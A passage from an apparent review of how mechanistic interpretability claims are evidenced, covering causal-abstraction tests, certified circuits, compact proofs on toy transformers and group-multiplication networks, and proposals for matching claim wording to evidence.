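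| Combine the results | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The evidence for the first step is strong. The clauses read from the network's activations matched the actual clauses on every test input, counting "A or B" and "B or A" as the same clause. The evidence for the second step is weaker, since the description was wrong about at least one of the 34 units on up to 18.2% of inputs.

The simple description did worse here, with an error rate of 30.9%. But when it replaced the network's first two parts, the output changed on at most 0.29% of inputs, compared with 1.3% for the detailed description. A researcher who looked only at outputs would have preferred the simple description, even though it was less accurate about the hidden units.

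Agreement on outputs is weak evidence of this network's method. The network is wrong on about 0.24% of inputs, so any correct 2-SAT solver would disagree with it about that often. The simple description disagrees with it on 0.29% of inputs, which is hardly different.

The third step is also an idealization. To make the replacement work, γ sets each active unit to 2, although α counts a unit as active at anything above 0.5. When Palumbo and colleagues used 0.5 in both directions, the output changed on up to 24.9% of inputs with the detailed description. The network seems to add up moderate signals from several units, which is not quite the same as checking whether any one is active. The results support the claim that the network tests assignments by brute force, but it matches the stated algorithm only approximately.

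To show that errors accumulate, they also replaced 1% of the clauses from their algorithm's first step with random ones. The component equivalence scores for the second and third steps didn't change, but the prefix equivalence error at the last step rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

### Modular addition again

The other case study is Nanda and colleagues' network, which adds numbers modulo 113. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the original evidence resembled tests of the two component axioms, and that nobody had tested the prefix axioms. They split the proposed algorithm into three steps: encoding the inputs, adding the angles and choosing the best answer. With learned linear maps for α and γ, the interpretation passed on every test input, which gives an upper limit of 0.0335% on the error.

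This result is less impressive than it sounds because it depends on which values count as equal. The axioms require exact equality, which continuous values such as cosines almost never satisfy, so the researchers had to choose their own criteria. They rounded the encoded inputs to three decimal places. They counted two states of the summed angles as equal if both led to the same results later in the network and in the algorithm. When they instead rounded the summed angles to one decimal place, the error limit for both equivalence axioms was 100%.

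The equality rule for the summed angles comes close to assuming what the equivalence axioms are supposed to test, because it ignores any difference that doesn't affect the answer. The perfect score is good evidence that the algorithm's pieces can replace the network's, but weak evidence that the hidden units hold the cosine and sine of the summed angle. It cannot settle the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and report that the network does not represent the summed angles exactly.

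### Certifying a circuit over a whole region

Palumbo and colleagues estimate error rates from samples, much as Csmith tests compilers with random programs. Hadad and colleagues use a solver instead, and their method gives a guarantee for infinitely many inputs.

They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input, which turns the pair into a single combined model with two sets of outputs. In the copy, everything outside the circuit is fixed at zero. A verification program then looks for any input in a stated region on which the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. If f_G is the full network and f_C the circuit, the certificate says that

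|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within a radius ε of a given image.

Here ε is a distance between inputs, not an error rate. For the image classifiers, the outputs compared are the scores for the correct class.

Hadad and colleagues ran the usual part-by-part search for a circuit twice, once using the verifier to decide which parts could be removed and once using an ordinary check on the sampled images alone. Each circuit covers a batch of three images. The table shows the average circuit sizes and how many circuits from the ordinary search stayed within δ over the whole region.

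| Images | Parts in the network | Radius ε | Tolerance δ | Size, ordinary search | Size, certified search | Ordinary circuits that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 units | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
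| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

(A filter is a group of units that responds to the same pattern anywhere in an image.) All the certified circuits held, as their construction guarantees, and they were only slightly larger. So most circuits that matched the network on the sampled images failed to match it on some very similar image. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ordinary search checked only three images. Also sampling nearby images would probably produce more robust circuits, though without a guarantee.

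Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the replacement values. In this test, the parts outside the circuit may take any values they take on inputs in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation passed, depending on the network and the method.

The regions are small, and enlarging them soon makes the certified circuits less useful because they include nearly the whole network. With a radius of 0.05 on the handwritten digits, none of the ordinary circuits held across the region, and the certified ones needed an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 units. The search is also slow, taking about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search. The verifier ran out of time on 1% to 5% of the final checks. Exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast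 in every case.

These certificates do well on three of the four criteria. They state the inputs and the outputs exactly, and a failed check can produce a counterexample. But they involve no algorithm, so there are no intermediate variables to relate to the network's states. They support a component claim near particular images. Even that claim is narrower than it may seem, because a circuit can keep the correct class's score within δ and still rank another class higher. (Hadad and colleagues also tried a version that requires the winning class to stay the same.)

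### Comparing two networks when nobody knows the algorithm

Engineers sometimes need to compare two compiled programs without the source code. Similarly, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what that interpretation is.

Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply it, they create variants of each network by changing parts outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the network's method unchanged. They then test whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. Two networks count as similar if a linear map can predict each one's activations from the other's.

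If both networks use the same method, the network's own variant should be the closer match only about half the time. If p is the share of comparisons that it wins, the score, called congruity, is

1 − |2p − 1|.

This is 1 when p is a half, and 0 when a network always resembles its own variant more.

Sun and Toneva tried the test on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates. From each program they produced 100 transformers with different weights and designs. Networks from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how closely related two methods are.

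They then applied the test to the indirect object task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia, a family of open language models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, researchers could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to the one with 2.8 billion. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

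The scores are hard to compare across experiments. GPT-2's general next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its method for naming parts of speech, which is higher than the average congruity between two ways of sorting a list. The test also requires a correct circuit, since changing a part that the circuit wrongly omits could change the method. A high score supports only the claim that two networks work alike, so it is evidence that one of them implements a particular algorithm only if other evidence has already shown that the other does.

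### Where the analogy breaks down

A compiler starts from a known source program that defines the correct behavior, so if a check finds a real mismatch, the compiler is wrong. A researcher who studies a trained network has to guess the "source", so a mismatch usually means the guess is wrong. The researcher then naturally revises the guess and tests again, but each revision weakens the evidence unless the new test uses new inputs.

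The guess also has to be complete enough to run. Palumbo and colleagues sketch how their axioms would apply to the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, but they could not carry out the full test because the published account is incomplete. It does not specify how the model combines several heads that do the same job, or whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name itself, its position, or both. A compiler check could not begin with such gaps in the source program. The approach is useful for exposing these gaps, even when no test follows.

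Compiler engineers also know what kinds of change to expect. Necula's tool can confirm that r + g is the right new value because it uses the same rules of algebra as GCC. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways training might encode a variable, so researchers usually have to learn from data how to translate between the network's states and the algorithm's.

The biggest difference is how much error is acceptable. A compiler that mistranslates 1% of programs is broken, but an interpretation that fails on 1% of inputs may be the best available. Researchers who accept some error have to justify the amount. One way, as with the 2-SAT network, is to compare it with the error a rival algorithm would get.

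These differences make compiler verification proofs hard to transfer to neural networks, but the four criteria still apply. A researcher can state the inputs, the outputs and the relation between states even when the match is imperfect, and can publish the inputs on which the match fails.

Palumbo and colleagues also describe a more literal version of the analogy, in which a compiler would turn readable algorithms into neural networks. The strongest evidence for an interpretation would be that compiling it reproduces the trained network, weight for weight. A weaker requirement is that the compiled network has the same design and size as the trained one. They leave both requirements as goals for future work. Compilers from RASP to transformers already exist, but the weaker requirement would not distinguish P from Q if both fit into the same design.

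## The view that an explanation should yield a proof

The certificates that Hadad and colleagues compute for circuits hold only near particular images. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out a more ambitious standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They aim to prove a theorem about a network's performance over all its inputs, and they treat the length of the proof as a measure of how well we understand the network.

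Running a network on every input and recording each calculation proves exactly how accurate it is, but this brute-force proof is extremely long. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% needs no calculation, because that is true of every network. Running a perfect network on half of its inputs proves that it is at least 50% accurate. None of these proofs requires understanding the network. Someone who does understand it should be able to prove a high accuracy with much less calculation than brute force, because they know which inputs the network processes in the same way.

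The adding network from earlier shows how this could work. With numbers from 1 to 10, brute force takes 1,000 checks. If the network follows the P algorithm, its state after the first stage depends only on x + y and z. We can confirm this for x and y by checking their 100 pairs. There are then 19 possible sums and 10 values of z, so the second stage needs 190 checks, making 290 in all. This shortcut fails for a network that follows the Q algorithm, because it reaches different states for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3).

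In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Gross explains that a proof's length includes only the time needed to check it, not the time spent finding it, so a researcher can study a network for months without making the proof any longer.

### The form of the theorem

Let M be the network and D a distribution of inputs t with correct answers l. A function f scores each output. The theorem has the form

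E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where E is the average over D. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The proof has two parts:

- **C** is a program that reads the network's weights and calculates b.
- **Q** is a mathematical argument that, for any weights whatsoever, C never returns more than the network's true average score.

The complete proof is Q together with a record of running C on the network. Since Q is short compared with the weights, Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations that C performs. They measure tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

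C uses the explanation to simplify the network, which leaves a remainder that the explanation doesn't cover. A proof has to hold in the worst case, so unlike ordinary ablation, it assumes that the remainder takes whatever values hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 points over every other answer on some group of inputs. If we can prove that the rest of the network never changes this lead by more than 3, the network must be right on the whole group. If the best limit we can prove is 6, we have to count the group as wrong, even if the rest of the network never changes the lead by more than 1. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore never above the true accuracy, but it can be far below it.

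### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 transformers, trained from different random starting points to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no hidden units. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, are few enough to try them all. The networks' average accuracy was 0.9992.

Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. When a number increases by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The copying works for all numbers except those below about 7, and only about one input in 8,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Ablating the part of the attention calculation that depends on position changed the average accuracy only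 from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. The table shows five of them, with averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of values that someone would still have to read from the network after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
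|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and the unimportance of order | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | Also the growth of attention with size | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | The same | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.349 |
| Quadratic attention | Also the simple structure of the attention calculation | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 0.316 |

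The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees 95% accuracy. It relies on an attention head returning a weighted average of what it reads, so the network's behavior on a complicated sequence lies between its behaviors on simpler ones. For (7, 12, 50, 9), the proof only has to check sequences such as (7, 7, 50, 9) and (12, 12, 50, 9), which keep the largest and last numbers but have only one other value. If the network is right on all the related simple sequences, it must be right on the original.

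This saving grows with the length of the input. Gross told Filan that brute force takes about a minute for four numbers, but for 20 numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. The computation needed for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the input length.

The sub-cubic proof uses more of the explanation. Because the head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest, the proof can treat them as one group and assume its worst member each time. It also finds the worst case for each path through the network separately. It needs about one-sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, but the guaranteed accuracy falls to 70%.

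The trick that raises the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 shows how understanding helps. Suppose we need the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can vary only two of the three variables at a time. Let y be 0 or 10, let z be 0 or 1, and let f = −y and g = y + z. The true minimum of the sum is 0. If we minimize f and g separately, we get −10 + 0 = −10, because the first minimum uses y = 10 and the second uses y = 0. But if we know that g depends mostly on y, we can subtract its average over z, which is y + 0.5, from g and add it to f. The first part is then always 0.5 and the second is at least −0.5, so the bound is 0, the true minimum.

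Gross and colleagues also found that a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. The explanation describes the main attention calculation as a 64-by-64 table in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. No trained network fits this description perfectly, but those that fitted it better had higher guaranteed accuracy. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

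The results support the claim that understanding can shorten a proof. They are weaker evidence for the converse, that every short proof requires understanding, because Gross and colleagues designed almost all of the proofs around the same explanation. The researchers also say they gained no "qualitatively novel insights" from the proofs, although one showed that a path around the attention head hardly depends on the last number in the sequence.

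### How small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four matrices. Each consists of one or two strong patterns and a small remainder that looks like random noise. Multiplying the matrices shows that the combined remainder is small too. But a shorter proof has to avoid this multiplication, so it must allow for the possibility that the four remainders reinforce one another.

Consider a sum of 10,000 numbers, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 1 or less. If we know only the size of each number, we have to allow for a total as large as 100. Another round of multiplication can enlarge this overestimate. When Gross and colleagues simplified each attention matrix separately, their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy was close to zero. A more careful limit gave the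 0.316 in the last row of the table.

Multiplying a few matrices is feasible even in a large network. Hidden units are harder to analyze, because each may be active on some inputs and inactive on others. Checking every combination of active and inactive units can take as much computation as running the network on every input.

Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the noise stays small. If they are right, someone could understand everything systematic about a network and still be unable to write a short proof about it. This is a serious objection to requiring proof for understanding. They suggest retraining networks to suppress the noise, or using estimates instead of proofs for the parts that seem random.

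### A dispute over shuffles

Researchers have also used proofs in a disagreement about what a small network computes. Five cards in a row can be shuffled in 120 ways, including leaving them alone, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. These shuffles form a mathematical group called S₅. The networks in this dispute have a single layer of hidden units. They receive two shuffles, g and h, and have to name the combined shuffle gh. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

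Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use matrices. One can assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation, and a group has several. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for g and h.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for gh.
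3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when the two cancel completely, which happens if c = gh.

For addition on a clock face, the matrices are rotations, and this procedure becomes the clock algorithm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the same setup for *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their main example, a coset is the set of all shuffles that move the card in one given position to another given position. For instance, the 24 shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1 form a coset.

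On their account, a hidden unit can test whether the combined shuffle belongs to this coset. The first shuffle moves the card from position 5 to some position k, and the unit receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on k. The second shuffle moves the card from some position j to position 1, and the unit receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on j. The two numbers cancel only if j and k are the same, which means the card ends up in position 1. If the sum is positive, the unit becomes active and counts against that outcome. Another unit with the signs reversed covers the negative sums. There are 25 combinations of starting and final positions, and together the tests identify the shuffle. Other units use other kinds of coset, including the division into odd and even shuffles.

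Chughtai and colleagues had offered four lines of evidence, and Stander and colleagues answered each of them.

| Evidence | What Chughtai and colleagues found | How Stander and colleagues answered |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores | The algorithm's predictions, using two representations, explained 84.8% of the variance. | Counting the cosets that gh and c share produces similar scores. |
| Input and output weights | Entries from the matrices of the same two representations accounted for nearly all of the input weights and 94% of the output weights. | The weights do favor certain representations, but this follows from the cosets. They found no lookup table of matrices, except for odd and even shuffles. |
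| Hidden units | The researchers could recover the matrix for gh from the activations. | They found no matrix multiplication, with the same exception. |
| Ablation | Removing the main pattern for gh raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the patterns for g and h alone did no harm. | Units that respond to cosets are also essential to performance. |

Stander and colleagues supported their own account with experiments on 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on the corresponding group for six cards. For over 99% of the hidden units, they found a family of cosets within which the unit's input varied less than it did overall, and for most units it was practically constant. They also replaced the rule that sets negative sums to zero with one that makes them positive. This should help if a unit only needs to distinguish zero from everything else, and the average loss did fall, from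 about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

### What both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found further structure that connects the two accounts. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues noticed rearrange a small set of points among the same positions. With four cards, for example, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle of the cards turns or reflects the tetrahedron in a way that shuffles its corners identically. With five cards, a common arrangement is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

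Each hidden unit in this arrangement corresponds to a pair of points, p and q. Write R(g) for the matrix of shuffle g, and let v be a fixed vector that all the units share. The score for a candidate c is

−Σ (p · R(c)q) × max(0, p · R(g)v − v · R(h)q),

where the sum runs over all pairs of points and the dot multiplies two vectors to give a single number. Since the matrices only rearrange the points, we can relabel the points and get the same sum in another form:

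−Σ (p · R(g⁻¹ch⁻¹)q) × max(0, v · (p − q)).

The shuffle g⁻¹ undoes g. If c is the right answer, g⁻¹ch⁻¹ leaves every card in place, and the first factor is p · q. This product is largest when p and q are the same point, but then the second factor is zero. The largest penalties therefore disappear for the right answer. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some representations, this always gives the right answer the highest score.

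Their account explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set of points has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the network needs at least 25 hidden units for the first and 100 for the second.

The second formula also makes a short proof possible, because it depends only on g⁻¹ch⁻¹. If a network that follows the formula exactly is right about one pair of shuffles, it is right about all 14,400. Wu and colleagues use this in a program with four steps:

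1. Build an ideal network that follows the formula exactly, using the labels that the explanation gives to the real network's hidden units.
2. Run the ideal network once to find the right answer's lead over the other answers.
3. Calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this possible difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

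They tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. For about half the networks it guaranteed nothing. When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that 45 departed from the explanation. In some, v varied between units, and others had no units for certain pairs of points. Among the remaining 55, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%.

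This is some of the best evidence for the standard. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier studies reported, so the researchers could not use those properties to tell which networks the new explanation fitted. The failed proofs led them to the ones it did not fit.

Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. A program based on cosets guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, because the coset account does not specify the units' exact values, and the network fails under the worst choice of values. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where the coset account cannot be correct, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions therefore support the coset account less strongly than they had seemed to.

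Still, a bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. Both earlier studies described real patterns in the individual units, but mistakenly inferred a complete algorithm from them without establishing how the units work together. The newer account explains how they work together in roughly half of the networks. What the other networks compute is still partly unexplained.

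### What a short proof supports

The program that Wu and colleagues wrote must never overstate the network's accuracy, even if someone labels the hidden units wrongly, though it may then return a low bound. Because the bound is true even if the explanation is false, by itself it supports only a function claim, that the network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of the stated inputs. Brute force supports the strongest such claim and needs no explanation.

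Only a proof that is both short and tight can support an algorithm claim, because a short proof can give a useless bound and a tight one can simply check every input. To be short, a proof must group many inputs together or replace many calculations with a few. This loses little accuracy only if the network has the regularities that the proof relies on. In the S₅ networks with high bounds, the proof shows that the real network stays close enough to one that follows the formula exactly, which would be surprising if the labels were wrong.

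Work on modular addition illustrates the difference between a complete check and an explanation. Zhong and colleagues had described the output of a network's hidden layer by going through every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that this description explains nothing because it is as long as the thing it describes. They found that the hidden units together approximate the area under a curve, each contributing one thin strip. This let them bound the network's error without trying every input.

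However, a proof supports only the parts of an explanation that it uses. The cubic proof for Max-of-4 gives a strong bound, but it would work just as well for a network whose attention grew with size in a very different way. The proofs that rely on more of the explanation give much weaker bounds. The 95% figure is therefore not evidence for the full account of how the head finds the largest number.

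A short, tight proof does not show that an explanation is unique either. The network that adds x, y and z all at once fits both P and Q, and it allows equally short proofs that group inputs by x + y or by y + z.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared compact proofs with three other approaches, including circuits, using criteria from the philosophy of science. They regard compact proofs as promising because the method rewards accuracy and simplicity together, while most researchers who study circuits pay less attention to simplicity. Jaburi also worked on the S₅ proofs. They add that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

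### Towards larger networks

One obstacle is that people have had to design a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. Gross hopes to automate this work. It is hard to tell whether an AI system has labeled the parts of a network correctly, but if the system produces a proof, we can judge its understanding by the proof's length and tightness. The system could use a great deal of computation to search for the proof, since only the time needed to check it counts.

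*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general method for turning a trained description of a network into a proof. A crosscoder is a small separate network that describes the activations in all the layers at once, using a few active "features" from a large dictionary. The researchers trained one with 1,536 features on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. If the features hardly affect one another, a proof could work through them instead of running the whole model on every story. It would put an upper limit on the model's average error over a chosen set of texts only.

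The proof starts with the error that the model would make if the crosscoder described its last layer perfectly. It then adds a limit on how wrong that description could be, which it calculates layer by layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error in this layer.

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, a small error at the start could become 1,024 times as large by the end. The new error in each layer includes the effect of interactions between features.

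To estimate the interactions, the researchers measured how much of the total feature strength at each hidden unit came from the strongest feature. On average, it was only 30%. They then trained crosscoders with a penalty for interactions, which raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. A stronger penalty raised it to 92%, but made the crosscoder's description of the activations 25% less accurate. In one test on the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each hidden unit preserved 63% of the performance that the crosscoder normally recovers, compared with 10% when it was trained without the penalty.

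The recipe gives useful bounds within a single layer of hidden units, but none for the whole model. Gross had told Filan to expect this, unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were pieces of text. The researchers have fully worked out the interactions only for hidden units, and their treatment of attention is preliminary. They expect better bounds to require longer proofs.

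## The view that the evidence must fit the wording of the claim

Some researchers think no single test should be the standard, because papers make different claims. They ask authors to state exactly what they are claiming and to supply the evidence that claim needs. An accurate probe is enough for "we can read the month from these activations". The claim "the model uses these activations to work out the month" needs an intervention, and "this is how the model works out the month" needs more evidence than one successful intervention.

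This view suits a field in which most results are partial. A researcher who has found five important attention heads should be able to publish that finding without a theorem, but shouldn't claim to have found an algorithm.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a rule from economics. Economists who claim that a policy caused a change are expected to state the conditions under which their data support that claim, so that critics can challenge those conditions. Lin and Liu call them identification assumptions and argue that interpretability researchers rely on them too, usually without saying so. For example, if replacing a head's activation changes the answer, a researcher might conclude that the head normally helps to produce the answer. This conclusion assumes that the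 replacement did not open a route through the network that is normally idle.

That assumption can fail. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), explains a case that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. An experimenter swaps activations along a direction that mixes two components, one that varies with the concept under study but has no effect on the output, and another that can affect the output but is normally dormant. The swap passes a signal from the first component to the second, so the output changes as predicted, but by a route that the network did not use before the experiment.

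Lin and Liu looked for stated assumptions in ten papers, including the studies of the indirect object circuit and of Alpaca. None had a section listing them, though six discussed some. Five papers used a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of stated assumptions to support a causal claim, and three more partly did so. The other two kept the scores and the assumptions separate, and both were studies of how such methods fail.

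One person rated these ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. For a second audit, two people rated 30 papers. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, and they found scores used in place of assumptions in 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the raters. But the raters saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which rarely show whether a paper has such a section. The second audit is therefore evidence only about how researchers word their abstracts.

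Lin and Liu are also too harsh in saying that Wang and colleagues "never engaged with" the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and used their completeness test to look for such pathways.

The proposed rule has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about associations.
2. If it is about causes, name the method that is supposed to establish it.
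3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Suppose a researcher swaps the activations of the units that supposedly hold x + y in the adding network. Under this rule, they would state the assumption that later layers often receive activations like the swapped ones, and check it by comparing the swapped activations with ordinary ones. They would add that, if the assumption is false, the swap shows how to control the answer but not how the network normally computes it.

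### Pearl's ladder

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of a claim with its evidence on a three-step scale from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on the mathematics of cause and effect. The paper's example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | Example of a claim |
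|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go with B? | We can predict refusal from this layer's activations. |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | The model complied with this harmful prompt, but it would have refused if these activations had been different. |

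Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often authors claim more than their evidence supports. Under human oversight, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and rated which rung each claim's method and wording belonged to. Probing counted as association and ablation as intervention, while words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual.

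The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of claims, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. Most of these claims were one rung higher, typically in a study that changed activations and then described "the circuit". The average rate of such mismatches was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work.

These figures are uncertain. The study ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims that had failed only because of conventional phrasing, the rate fell to 47%. Seven language models, including Opus again, also rated the same claims from a fixed prompt, with rates from 34% to 66%. Their agreement on the wording fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how a reader could interpret the wording, not whether the findings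 are wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that the paper uses two different scales. The pilot study places "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors places it on the association rung. An author could follow the checklist by writing "encodes" after a probing study, yet overclaim by two rungs on the pilot's scale. The pilot also classes interchange interventions as interventional, while the checklist classes them as counterfactual.

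The ladder also suits networks less well than it suits people. Counterfactuals are hard in medicine because no doctor can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same input with one activation changed, so many questions about single inputs are easy to answer. Ruling out rival explanations is usually harder. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, since several explanations can fit evidence from the right rung. A claim that an explanation is unique also requires comparing it with its rivals, which no rung does.

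### Predicting first, and choosing between explanations

Careful wording does not stop researchers from revising a hypothesis after seeing the results, as Redwood Research did with induction. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a procedure that guards against this:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, record it before generating the test data, and check it on networks that played no part in forming it.
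2. **Intervene.** Change the mechanism by editing weights or fixing activations, with control experiments and with changes of different sizes.
3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud applied this to a claim about Elman networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The claim concerned dimensions of the network's state that do not vary with the input. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the positive cases. Editing the proposed mechanism had the expected disruptive effect in all 393 trials. The procedure also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, which matters because passing a test that accepts every hypothesis would not be evidence for any of them.

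The procedure tests claims about a population of networks. Nobody can train 300 copies of a large language model to check a claim about it, so researchers would have to record predictions about new prompts or new interventions instead.

When several explanations survive such tests, researchers still have to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi were partly responding to the dispute over shuffles. Their criteria are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is fruitfulness, which means fitting data that were not available when someone devised the explanation. Another is being hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

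log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) measures its complexity. E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score. Adding an exception for every awkward result therefore doesn't help unless each exception improves the fit by more than it adds to the complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that account for several phenomena with the same parts, and they criticize circuit research for usually treating each task separately. These criteria go beyond whether a claim's wording fits the evidence, because two carefully worded claims can have equal experimental support while one is simpler or explains more. But they concede that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity, so two researchers could rank the same explanations differently by these criteria.

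### How language models add numbers

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers described addition in language models as a bag of heuristics, as trigonometry, as a set of lookup tables and as base-10 arithmetic.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, it reported a circuit for the four basic operations with a faithfulness of 96% under mean ablation. About 200 hidden units in each of the middle and late layers accounted for most of the computation for each operation. Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those numbers.

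The researchers sorted 91% of the important units into types like this and then disabled one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that matched the type's pattern, and it fell less on other problems. They concluded that the models use an unordered collection of rules rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. The experiments support the presence of rules better than the absence of an algorithm, because parts that each follow a simple rule can together carry out an algorithm, as the transistors in a processor do.

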